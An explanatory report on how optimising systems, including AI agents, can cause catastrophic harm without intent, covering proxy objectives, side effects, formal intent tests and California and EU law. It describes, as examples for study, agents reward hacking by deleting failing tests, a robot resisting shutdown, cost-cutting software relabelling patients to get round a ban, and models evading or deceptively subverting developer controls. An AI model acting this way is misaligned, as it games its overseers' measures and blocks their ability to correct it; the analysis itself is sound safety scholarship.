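# Catastrophic Accidents from Optimising Systems: How Harm Can Arise Without Intent

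## Optimising systems, accidents and the claim at issue

An optimising system searches among possible actions or designs for the ones that score highest on some measure. Examples include the software that picks a delivery van's route and the training process behind a modern AI agent. Since at least 1960, writers on automation have worried that such a system could cause a disaster that its designers, its users and the system itself did not intend. A newer version of the worry is that this could happen even when the fatal error looks like noise.

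### Two optimising systems

A programmer can write a route planner for a van by hand. The program stores the map as a network of junctions joined by roads, each with a travel time in minutes. Starting from the van's position, it records the quickest known time to each junction, repeatedly extends the search from the unexplored junction with the shortest recorded time, and stops once no other route to the destination could be faster. If the ring road takes 14 minutes and a lane past a primary school takes 13, the planner returns the route along the lane. Nothing in the program represents the children, so their presence cannot change the route.

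*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. Whether a system counts as an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, regardless of how it behaves from outside. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search; its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers also run no search. An online essay, *The ground of optimization*, draws the boundary more widely, around a closed physical system that contains both the thing being optimised and whatever optimises it. The narrower definition is more useful for thinking about accidents because it directs attention to what the search scores and what it leaves out.

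Language-model agents are a harder case. A language model produces text, and an agent is a language model connected to tools, so that some of its text runs as commands that edit files, query databases or send messages. Developers train coding agents partly by reinforcement learning. In rough outline, the agent receives a software fault to repair and makes many attempts. After each attempt, a program runs the project's unit tests (small automatic checks that a piece of code does what it should) and issues a reward if they pass. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's numerical weights to make action sequences like the rewarded ones more probable. The cycle repeats over many tasks.

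The training algorithm is an optimiser, since it searches through possible weights for those that earn more reward. It is less clear whether the finished model is one too. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) points out that a language model is not an optimiser before reinforcement learning, and that developers have to train it to act as one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) observes that training a system on reward does not show that it maximises that reward in use. Still, an agent that drafts a repair, runs the tests and revises until they pass is searching in the ordinary sense, whatever happens inside the network. It seems fair to count it as an optimising system, though an unreliable one.

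The objective of such a system is the measure that people give it, which is minutes of travel for the planner and tests passed for the agent. Both objectives are proxies, meaning that they only approximate what people want. The van's owner wants a quick journey that hurts no one, and the developer wants software that works. An agent that deleted a failing test would raise its score without fixing the fault. This would be reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not want.

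### From the bottle factory to the vase

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) disputed the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He cited a checkers program that learned from the record of earlier games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction.

Wiener's illustrations are still useful. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner if he learned too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learned to direct a war by playing war games could win on points and lose the country if the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. Wiener remarks that the boy might have drowned before finding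 the counter-spell if he had needed to look it up in his master's library. Each example combines a faulty purpose with a process that people cannot stop in time. Wiener concluded that when a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to interfere, we had better be sure we have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation".

By the 2010s, much of the public discussion of AI risk concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen goals. Six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley thought this made the subject needlessly speculative. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) treated the problem as ordinary engineering and used a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example.

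In one example, a cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. In another, a robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the designer rewards it only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the system causes that is neither its goal nor represented in its objective. Some side effects are harmless or even welcome, but the objective gives the system no reason to distinguish them from harmful ones.

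Amodei and colleagues used the word "accident" for any case in which a designer had some objective or task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the design went wrong:

- The designer may have written the wrong objective, as with the vase, or with a robot that disables its own vision so as to find no mess.
- The designer may know the right objective but find it too expensive to consult often, so that the system extrapolates badly from a few samples. Asking people whether they have lost something would protect a stray phone from the bin, but the robot cannot ask about every item.
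- The objective may be right and the training data or the model inadequate, as when a robot applies habits from the office to a factory floor.

An accident in this sense need not involve a broken part. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an out-of-date procedure, a language model that presents it as current, and a technician who follows it. Each component appears to have worked, but the repair is wrong. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, "accidental" describes harm that people did not intend, and a system can cause such harm while carrying out its task very effectively. The word does not mean that the harm is random. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) examined how well the 2016 scheme fits events outside the laboratory by matching three of the scheme's problems to real deployments and looking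 for what it had missed.

### What separates an accident from misuse and from a wrong goal

Intent means bringing about an outcome because one wants it, as an end or as a means. What it takes for a machine to have intent is disputed, but this rough definition is enough to distinguish accidents from two related kinds of harm. In misuse, a person wants the harm and uses the system to cause it. When a system deliberately pursues a wrong goal, its plan includes harm as an end or as a means, such as disabling the people who might switch it off. In an accident, the harm is neither an end nor a means in any person's or machine's plan.

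*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a statement of Google DeepMind's approach, draws the line elsewhere. It separates misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which are harms that arise between many people, organisations and systems with no single one at fault. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, whereas a mistaken one does not know that it is causing harm. For example, an agent running a power grid may overload a transmission line and cause a power cut because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance.

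The two tests can give different results for the same case. A robot's camera might register the vase and its planner might correctly predict the fall, while its objective gives the fall no weight. This looks like misalignment by the test of knowledge, since Shah and colleagues use a very broad notion of knowing. But it is an accident by the test of intent, because smashing the vase is neither the robot's goal nor a means to it. The argument at issue concerns accidents in this wider sense, which include some cases that are called misalignment elsewhere.

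In one early count, most AI failures were accidents. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reviewed the 92 incidents then in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in 8. The count depends on what people chose to report, and it predates the AI agents now in use. It also gives every incident the same weight, so it cannot show whether accidents or attacks do more damage.

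In this report, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of many deaths or very large losses that is hard or impossible to reverse. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020), which grades side effects from mild to safety-critical, cites a broken vase as damage that a robot could not undo, however skilled it was. That damage is irreversible but too small to count as a catastrophe. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) set a far higher threshold. They reserve "catastrophic" for events that affect about a tenth of the world's population, with the Black Death as a precedent, and class a regional power cut as a local harm. An argument that succeeds under this report's definition may well fail under theirs.

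### Three ways for a failure to seem random

People call a failure random for several different reasons, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

**The outcome can vary** when someone repeats the same task. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran agents built on 15 models through each of their tasks five times. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. With the temperature at zero, such variation has to come from sources like rounding in the arithmetic or changing load on the servers. An average score doesn't show this variation. If two agents each succeed on 90 tasks in 100, one may always fail the same ten, so its operator can learn which tasks not to give it,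 while the other may fail a different ten on every run.

**Observers cannot foresee it.** A failure may have a definite cause and still surprise everyone. Williams and Yampolskiy describe "bursting", a fault of the adaptive controllers that engineers introduced in industry in the 1970s and 1980s. Such a controller continually re-estimates the numbers in its model of the plant. During a long calm spell, the incoming signal varies too little to determine those numbers, so the estimates drift. Eventually the controller starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes the signal vary enough for the estimates to recover, and the plant settles again. Chance plays no part in this, but an operator who did not know the mechanism would see a steady machine become unstable for no apparent reason and then recover.

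Hägele and colleagues ask whether capable AI systems will fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions further no goal. They expect many failures to resemble industrial accidents. In their summary, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but becomes absorbed in French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

Whether a failure serves a goal is separate from whether it repeats across runs. An agent that issues the same useless command on every run is repeatable but serves no goal. An agent that cheats on its tests may use a different trick each time, but the tricks have an obvious purpose. This distinction matters because Hägele and colleagues measure how much of a model's error changes between runs (its variance) and draw conclusions about whether its failures have a purpose. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, an online reply,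 argues similarly that their single figure pools at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies. The objection does not challenge the measurements, but it limits what one can infer from them about goals.

### The argument in five premises

The idea that AI failures will be messy can sound reassuring. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the authors of the hot-mess paper, had suggested in 2023 that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, which counts against the picture of a machine bent on one wrong goal. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a response to him, denies that this settles much, on the ground that a system need not be "supercoherent" to cause a catastrophe single-handedly. That denial is the claim at issue. Spelled out, it rests on five premises:

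1. Severe harm does not require intent.
2. Optimising an incomplete objective can damage what the objective omits.
3. Learned systems make errors outside the data they learned from, and optimisation favours the options that they overrate.
4. Under certain conditions a random-seeming error can be catastrophic.
5. Some present deployments meet those conditions.

The premises need different kinds of support. Those about intent, omitted values and overrated options could all be true without any disaster occurring. A film recommender, for example, may err in each of these ways and do no more than waste its users' evening. Support for the premise about conditions has to show how an error grows and why nothing stops it. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise insist that an argument for catastrophe must name the mechanism, show how the deployment lets it have serious effects, and establish why the safeguards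 would fail. The last premise is a factual claim about hospitals, markets, power grids and the like, so it could become true even if it is false now.

Shah and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They judge severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, so they leave mistakes out of their programme. They argue that testing and other standard safety practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and should work about as well on AI mistakes. Part of the disagreement, as they partly concede, is about what counts as "severe", since they mean harm to humanity as a whole. The rest depends on whether operators adopt the remedies Shah and colleagues propose, which include keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes, checking its actions with a separate safeguard, and deploying it in stages. The fifth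 premise is probably false if operators do these things, but if they don't, the record with human mistakes is much less reassuring.

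## Does harm require intent?

An agent may want a harm as an end, use it as a means to something else, foresee it as a by-product, or not represent it at all. In the modest sense that applies to machines, an outcome is an end if the objective rewards it, a means if the plan depends on it to reach a high score, and foreseen if the system's model predicts it.

Suppose a hospital installs software to cut its costs. In each version below, the hospital saves £2 million in a year and ten patients die who would otherwise have lived.

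| Relation to the deaths | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
| End | A programmer who meant to subtract deaths from the score has added them by mistake, so the software looks for decisions that kill patients. |
| Means | The score counts only money. The software's model predicts that the most expensive long-stay patients will cost nothing once they die, so it withdraws their overnight monitoring. |
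| By-product | The score counts only money. The software sends surgical patients home two days early to free their beds. Its model predicts that some will die at home, but nothing in the score depends on this. |
| Not represented | The software sends surgical patients home two days early. Its model covers beds, staff and bills, and contains nothing about patients after they leave. |

If a thousand hospitals ran the software, ten thousand people would die in a year in every version, whether or not anything in the system represented them. So severe harm does not strictly require intent. But intent might still make severe harm so much more likely that the unintended cases hardly matter. To judge whether it does, we need to know where intent begins and what difference it makes.

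A manager who reads mortality figures may foresee deaths that a system's software does not represent. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) describes a federal class action against the American insurer UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs alleged that the company used an algorithm to deny claims for care after a hospital stay, matching patients to statistical patterns and overriding their doctors. Even if the allegation is true, the algorithm may have contained no information about what happened to those patients, and what the company's executives knew is a separate question.

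### Means and by-products

Much moral philosophy relies on the distinction between intending a harm and merely foreseeing it. Under the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence, a person may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect even if it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or a means. For example, the doctrine allows a doctor to give a dying patient enough morphine to relieve pain, foreseeing that it could shorten the patient's life, but not to kill the patient to end the pain.

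The doctrine also requires the good effect to be important enough to justify the harm, and a saving of £200,000 for each death would hardly qualify. The hospital's managers would therefore be wrong to accept the early discharges, even though the deaths are not part of the plan. For the study of accidents, the useful part of the doctrine is its classification, and one can accept that without accepting its moral conclusions.

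It is hard to give a general rule for how closely a harm must be tied to a means before it counts as part of it. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Someone might argue that the deaths of the long-stay patients are perhaps incidental too, because the software that withdraws monitoring needs only empty beds, and the hospital would save just as much if the patients recovered overnight and left. This sounds absurd, since in the actual plan the beds empty because the patients die. The problem is worse for machines because a programmer or a training process determines which events the model distinguishes. If a model has only a single variable for "bed vacated", it does not distinguish a death from a recovery, so software using it could kill patients to vacate beds without representing their deaths.

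### A formal test

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that draws the line in nearly the same place. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, were that other action also guaranteed to cause the outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect.

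The full definition uses a structural causal influence model. This is a diagram in which arrows connect the agent's decision, the events it may affect and the agent's utility (its score), together with rules for how each depends on the ones before it. The diagram represents the agent's own beliefs. Let $\pi$ be the policy that the agent follows and $\hat{\pi}$ an alternative that it could have followed. The agent intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome belongs to a set $Y$ for which

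$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

and if no smaller set would do. The left side is the expected total utility of the policy the agent follows. The right side is the expected total utility of the alternative when the outcomes in $Y$ keep the values they would have had under $\pi$. The symbol $W$ marks the circumstances in which they do so, and these too must include nothing superfluous.

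For the software that foresees deaths as a by-product, we can measure utility in millions of pounds saved, so early discharge scores 2 and ordinary discharge scores 0. If the ten deaths are held fixed and the hospital switches to ordinary discharge, the same patients die and the hospital saves nothing. The condition would then require 2 ≤ 0, which is false, so the software does not intend the deaths. If the freed beds are held fixed instead, ordinary discharge also scores 2 and the condition is met, so the software intends to free the beds.

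The result changes for the software that withdraws monitoring if the whole saving comes from the deaths. The bills would still stop if monitoring were restored but the deaths happened anyway. This alternative therefore scores 2, which makes the deaths intended.

Ward and colleagues prove two results that make the test easier to apply. First, an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision, through the outcome, to its utility. Second, the decision must actually cause the outcome in the agent's own model. The second result rules out intent for harms that the model does not represent and for the deaths of patients who, according to the model, would have died under any policy.

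A change in the accounts can be enough to turn a by-product into a means. Suppose the hospital must now pay whenever a discharged patient returns as an emergency. Patients who die at home do not return, which saves £0.3 million, so early discharge scores 2.3. Ordinary discharge scores 2 if only the beds are held fixed, 0.3 if only the deaths are, and 2.3 if both are. It matches early discharge only when both are fixed, so by the definition the software intends both. Yet it would have sent the same patients home if their deaths had saved nothing. The test therefore counts a harm as intended whenever it contributes to the score in this way, even if it did not change the decision. That seems too broad as an account of intention, but it would be a useful warning to an auditor that deaths now raise the software's score.

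Nobody can read a neural network's beliefs directly, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural version of the test, in which experimenters fix the outcome in the environment and see whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of a trained agent, it still went to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not its reason for going there, although anyone watching it during training might have thought so.

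The behavioural and belief-based versions agree only for an agent that always picks the best available policy, however its situation changes, and departs from its usual policy only for a strictly higher score. Language models fit this description only roughly, at best. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, a 2023 model, to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it complied. When they added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Perhaps the added words revealed what the instructions were for. Ward and colleagues also consider the possibility that GPT-4 understood the request from the start and weighed helpfulness against harm differently once the prompt changed, but their test does not show which explanation is right.

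### Why bad side effects look intended

Most people do not use the word "intentionally" as Ward and colleagues do. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits. The programme will also harm the environment in one story and help it in the other. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. He starts the programme, and the predicted side effect follows.

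Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the help, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. His attitude was the same in both stories. In a second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant who cares only about taking a hill and sends soldiers up it, moving them either into or out of the enemy's line of fire. The harm was called intentional by 77%, and 70% said the help was not. Across both experiments, readers gave an average of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise on a scale from 0 to 6. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of later work, lists replications across other cases, cultures and ages.

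Knobe's chairman closely resembles the software that predicts deaths and gives them no weight. If people judge machines as they judged him, they will tend to say that the software killed its patients intentionally. If early discharge had instead saved ten people from hospital infections, they would be much less likely to call that intentional. Knobe asked only about human beings, so the extension to machines is a guess. But if a bad result makes its cause look purposeful, investigators of AI accidents may search for a hostile goal when the fault is a missing variable. The bias would also tend to inflate counts of intentional failures, so it gives no reason to think that Williams and Yampolskiy's count of malicious incidents is too low.

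Knobe did not treat ordinary usage as the final authority. People may call a side effect intentional when it is not, and in his experiments they were more likely to call it intentional the more praise or blame they gave. Some may have been saying, in effect, that the chairman deserved blame. If so, they wanted a way to hold someone responsible, and the law can do that without finding intent.

### Risky agents without intentions

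Many legal rules make liability depend on what a person intended or knew. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, point out that a company might escape such liability by giving a task to software, because current AI systems do not have intentions as people do. They propose judging AI by objective standards, which are based on conduct and risk rather than state of mind, and holding the people who build and use it responsible.

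Ayres and Balkin borrow two techniques from existing law. The first is to ascribe an intention regardless of what the actor had in mind. In American tort law, if someone knows that his act is substantially certain to cause a result, courts treat him as if he had desired it. Ayres and Balkin would have courts presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The second technique is to set a standard of behaviour, such as reasonable care, and ask whether the conduct met it. Where the law would require proof that a human acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, Ayres and Balkin would ask only whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the AI had acted reasonably. Where the law already imposes a stricter duty, that duty would still apply, so a firm using AI to manage a client's money would owe the same highest level of care as a human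 adviser.

Ayres and Balkin explain why the law is often gentler with people than with AI programs. People who fear being punished for an honest mistake may say nothing, so American courts require proof of a guilty state of mind before punishing some kinds of speech. An AI program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. If a language model invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person, Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a defective product rather than a reckless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to reduce the risk.

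Under this approach, the hospital could be liable in all four versions. Where the software predicted the deaths, a court could ascribe an intention to it. Where the software had no data on discharged patients, a court could find that a reasonable hospital would have checked what happened to them. The approach is harder to apply to a failure nobody could have foreseen, because reasonable care and foreseeable consequences both depend on what people could have expected. Strict liability, which requires payment whether or not anyone was careless, would cover that case, but Ayres and Balkin would apply it only where the law already applies it to human beings.

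Writers disagree about whether AI systems lack intentions in the relevant sense. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experiments in which AI agents kept to their goals and developed their own strategies. They propose a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person. Sarma argues, by contrast, that training by optimisation compresses every value into a single number, so the resulting system can trade anything against anything else and can never treat a boundary as absolute. On her account, the system is an instrument, however sophisticated, and only people can be held responsible for what it does.

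If only agents in Sarma's sense can have intentions, such a system never intends the harm it causes, and the premise about intent becomes true, but only by definition. The software that withdraws monitoring would still have a plan that depends on patients dying, unlike the software that sends them home early. This difference affects what each will do next, whether or not it is called a difference in intent.

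### What counts in California and the European Union

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates companies that train the largest AI models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the law, gives its definition of "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

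- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The comparison with human crimes makes intent relevant again. Murder in California requires malice, which can include a conscious disregard for life. One of these models might discharge patients without supervision and kill more than 50 of them in a single incident. If its plan depended on their deaths, the comparison with murder would be fairly natural. If it predicted the deaths and gave them no weight, a lawyer could argue that this amounts to conscious disregard. If it did not represent the deaths, the nearest human crime would be manslaughter, which is not on the list. The legislature's opening findings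 mention catastrophic risks from both "malicious uses and malfunctions", but this last kind of malfunction would probably fall outside the definition unless the model had also evaded control.

SB 53 uses a broader term, "critical safety incident", for the events that developers must report. One kind is a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and its definition doesn't mention purpose. Another is a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls, which comes much closer to requiring intent.

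European law relies more consistently on outcomes. The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* reproduces the definition of a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to results such as a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Neither definition mentions intent.

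The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models, uses the Act's definitions. Its reporting deadlines depend on what happened. A company has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days to report that its model was involved in a death. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start either period.

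The code does not define "catastrophic risk", and its nearest equivalent is the Act's "systemic risk". A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. None of these conditions requires intent, and companies must consider major accidents when they list such risks. However, the restriction to advanced capabilities could exclude a disaster that an older model might also have caused. The code does treat goals as warning signs, since it lists the ability to evade human oversight as a possible source of risk.

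### Harm that meets resistance

A sceptic can accept all this and still hold that intent matters most in the worst cases, because people respond to harm. When early discharge starts to kill patients, nurses complain, a coroner investigates and a manager restores the old rules. Suppose a charity pays for a nurse to visit every discharged patient, and the visits prevent the deaths. Software that had foreseen the deaths as a by-product would carry on as before, because its savings would be unaffected. But software that relied on the deaths of the unmonitored long-stay patients would lose its savings if staff found a free way to keep them alive, and it would look for another way to save money. A system that keeps harming people who are trying to stop it has to register what they do and adapt, which looks like the pursuit of a goal.

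An unintended harm's toll is roughly its rate multiplied by the time people take to stop it. If a fault kills ten patients a year, a hospital that stops it within three months loses two or three. A system that acts to prevent correction can prolong the harm indefinitely.

But the goal that drives the resistance need not be harmful. Ward and colleagues give the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which resists being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee. Similarly, if a manager banned early discharge for surgical patients, cost-cutting software might protect its savings by recording those patients under another category. The deaths would continue despite human opposition, but they would still be a by-product of cutting costs. So sustained harm may require goal-directed behaviour without requiring an intention to harm.

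Harmful software can also stay in use without any ability to resist shutdown if the institution that owns it has a reason to keep it running. A hospital that needs the £2 million may keep using the software over its nurses' objections, and the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege something similar.

Some harms are done before anyone can respond. The code of practice lists features that can make a systemic risk worse, including high speed, chain reactions and effects that are hard or impossible to reverse. A system can cause such harm without outwitting anyone, as the broom does in Wiener's fable of the apprentice.

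These replies don't fully answer the objection. If people had months to stop a disaster, tried hard and failed, the most likely explanation would be that something was adapting to their efforts. This applies most to harms that meet Grey and Segerie's much higher threshold for catastrophe, since so much would have to go wrong before anyone managed to intervene. Forecasts of those harms depend heavily on whether a system's plan relies on the harm or on stopping people from correcting the system. That question matters less for a disaster that kills hundreds or thousands of people, because an accident can reach that size if it is fast, widespread or hard to notice, or if the people in charge have their own reasons to let it continue.

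## Side effects: what the objective leaves out

The hospital software that sent surgical patients home early contained nothing about what happened to them afterwards. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave a general reason to expect trouble from such omissions. He was replying to *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an essay on the website Edge in which Jaron Lanier dismissed much of the fear of AI as a new religion. Lanier argued that if cheap drones began killing people, it would hardly matter whether teenagers, an AI or "an utterly random process" directed them, since the drones would be the problem.

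In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of many variables when its objective depends on only some of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which may be very bad for people if they care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In the longer passage that AI Impacts reproduces in *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, his concern is a machine's "ability to make high-quality decisions", which does not require consciousness.

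The word "often" matters here because an omitted variable goes to an extreme only if moving it improves the score, although a very small gain is enough. Suppose a delivery company lets software drive a refrigerated van and scores it only on journey time. The software will drive as fast as the van can go. It will also switch off the refrigeration, even if the load is vaccines, because refrigeration takes a little power from the engine. But there is no reason for it to retune the radio, which doesn't affect journey time.

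The Alignment Forum post *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is not obviously true when a system only needs to set its variables to plausible values. For example, a van that has to arrive by noon can drive at an ordinary speed. But as the post's title suggests, minimising variance can be dangerous too. If the company scored the van on how little its arrival time varied, the software would score better by keeping other cars off the road.

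### When a partial objective does damage

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which what Russell said happens "often" always happens. In its model, a state of the world $s$ is a list of $L$ attributes, and a person's utility $U$ rises with each of them. A constraint function $C$ also rises with each attribute, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Once the constraint binds, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy utility that counts only some of the attributes, and the robot changes the world step by step to make the proxy as high as possible.

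Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective omits is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the objective includes, and get a higher score, so the world would not have settled.

This may be harmless if the floor is tolerable. The second theorem gives the exact condition for harm. It concerns the set of states that are both possible and worth at least $u$ to the person, where $u$ is any level of utility. If this set is compact (roughly, if it doesn't extend to infinity in any direction) for every $u$, then optimising any proxy that omits an attribute will eventually push utility below $u$, provided that the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the set is not compact for some $u$, then at least one incomplete proxy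 avoids this. The theorem covers every method of search, so a better algorithm doesn't help.

Suppose a hospital has 100 hours of nursing time a day and spends $a$ hours in operating theatres and $b$ hours on the wards, with $a + b = 100$. The value of this split to the hospital is $U = \ln a + \ln b$, so each extra hour in either place is worth less than the one before, but the software's score counts only $a$.

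| Theatre hours ($a$) | Ward hours ($b$) | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 (36 seconds) | about 0 |
| 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.61 |

If the software starts with 20 hours in theatres, the hospital improves while the software moves the first 30 hours there. Managers who check during this period will have good reason to trust the software. At 80 theatre hours the hospital is back where it started, and beyond that its results get much worse. As ward time falls from one hour to 36 seconds, the software's score rises by 1% while true utility falls from 4.60 to about zero. Utility falls without limit as $b$ approaches zero.

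How far this applies to real systems depends on the model's assumptions. The model assumes that attributes compete for resources. If the hospital could hire more theatre nurses without taking any from the wards, it could leave the ward hours at 80. The model also assumes that attributes left out of the objective never help those included in it. In a real hospital, surgeons cannot operate for long when the wards have too few nurses to take their patients, so software that planned a few days ahead would keep some ward nurses. Many things that people value are partly protected in this way, but only up to the point where more of them would no longer raise the score.

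The losses must also be steep at low values. If utility were $a + b$, every division of the hours would be worth 100 and the software could do no damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example lies in between. A website's designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. As the website optimises the proxy, utility rises, levels off and then falls. If no attribute can drop below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. The proxy's optimum has about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the rest, for a total of 14.1. That 30% loss is bad, but hardly a catastrophe. The logarithm gives a much worse result because it has no lower limit, whereas a real hospital's losses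 are limited by the number of its patients. Whether an omission leads to a catastrophe therefore depends on how much the system can destroy.

Finally, the robot in the theorem runs indefinitely on a single proxy. If someone had stopped the hospital's software at 60 theatre hours, utility would have been 7.78, higher than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore considered a version in which the person can replace the proxy or switch off the robot at regular intervals. In the worst case this helps very little, because a wasteful robot might destroy a huge amount of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in something it counts. The only safe choice is then to switch the robot off immediately.

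If the robot does not waste resources, the person can steadily improve the outcome by always counting the attributes with the highest sensitivity (the utility gained per unit of resource). In the hospital, the sensitivity of theatre time is $1/a$. At the start this is 0.05, against 0.0125 for ward time, so the person should count theatre time until the hours are evenly split and then stop. For this to work, the robot must change the world slowly relative to people's reactions, and it must let them change its objective. Wiener asked for much the same in 1960. The person must also be able to notice what is happening on the wards, which is often the hardest part in practice.

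### Side effects and reward hacking

Suppose the hospital now scores its software on the number of operations performed. The software moves nurses from the wards to the theatres, so surgeons perform more operations, but as a side effect patients on the wards die because nobody is watching them. If the software instead recorded each long operation as three short ones, that would be reward hacking, because its score would rise without anyone getting more surgery.

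The score is accurate in the first case, where patients died, but false in the second, where the records were false, so an auditor who counted the operations would find a problem only in the second. A single act can both game the score and cause a side effect, as when a coding agent deletes a failing test that the developer wanted to keep. An objective can also be a poor measure from the start, even if no one games it. For example, an American health algorithm used past spending on patients to estimate how much care they needed.

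### A price on changing the world

Since nobody can list everything that matters, a designer might try to discourage unnecessary change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives this idea some support. If a robot holds every omitted attribute constant, and its proxy matches the person's preferences over the rest, any increase in the proxy is a real improvement. But holding them all constant can be too strict. In a hospital where all 100 hours are already in use, holding ward time constant would also prevent any change in theatre time. It seems better to allow some impact but penalise it.

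Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied penalties of this kind at DeepMind. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s'$ is a baseline state for comparison, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets the price. The price should be high enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, and low enough to let it break eggs for an omelette.

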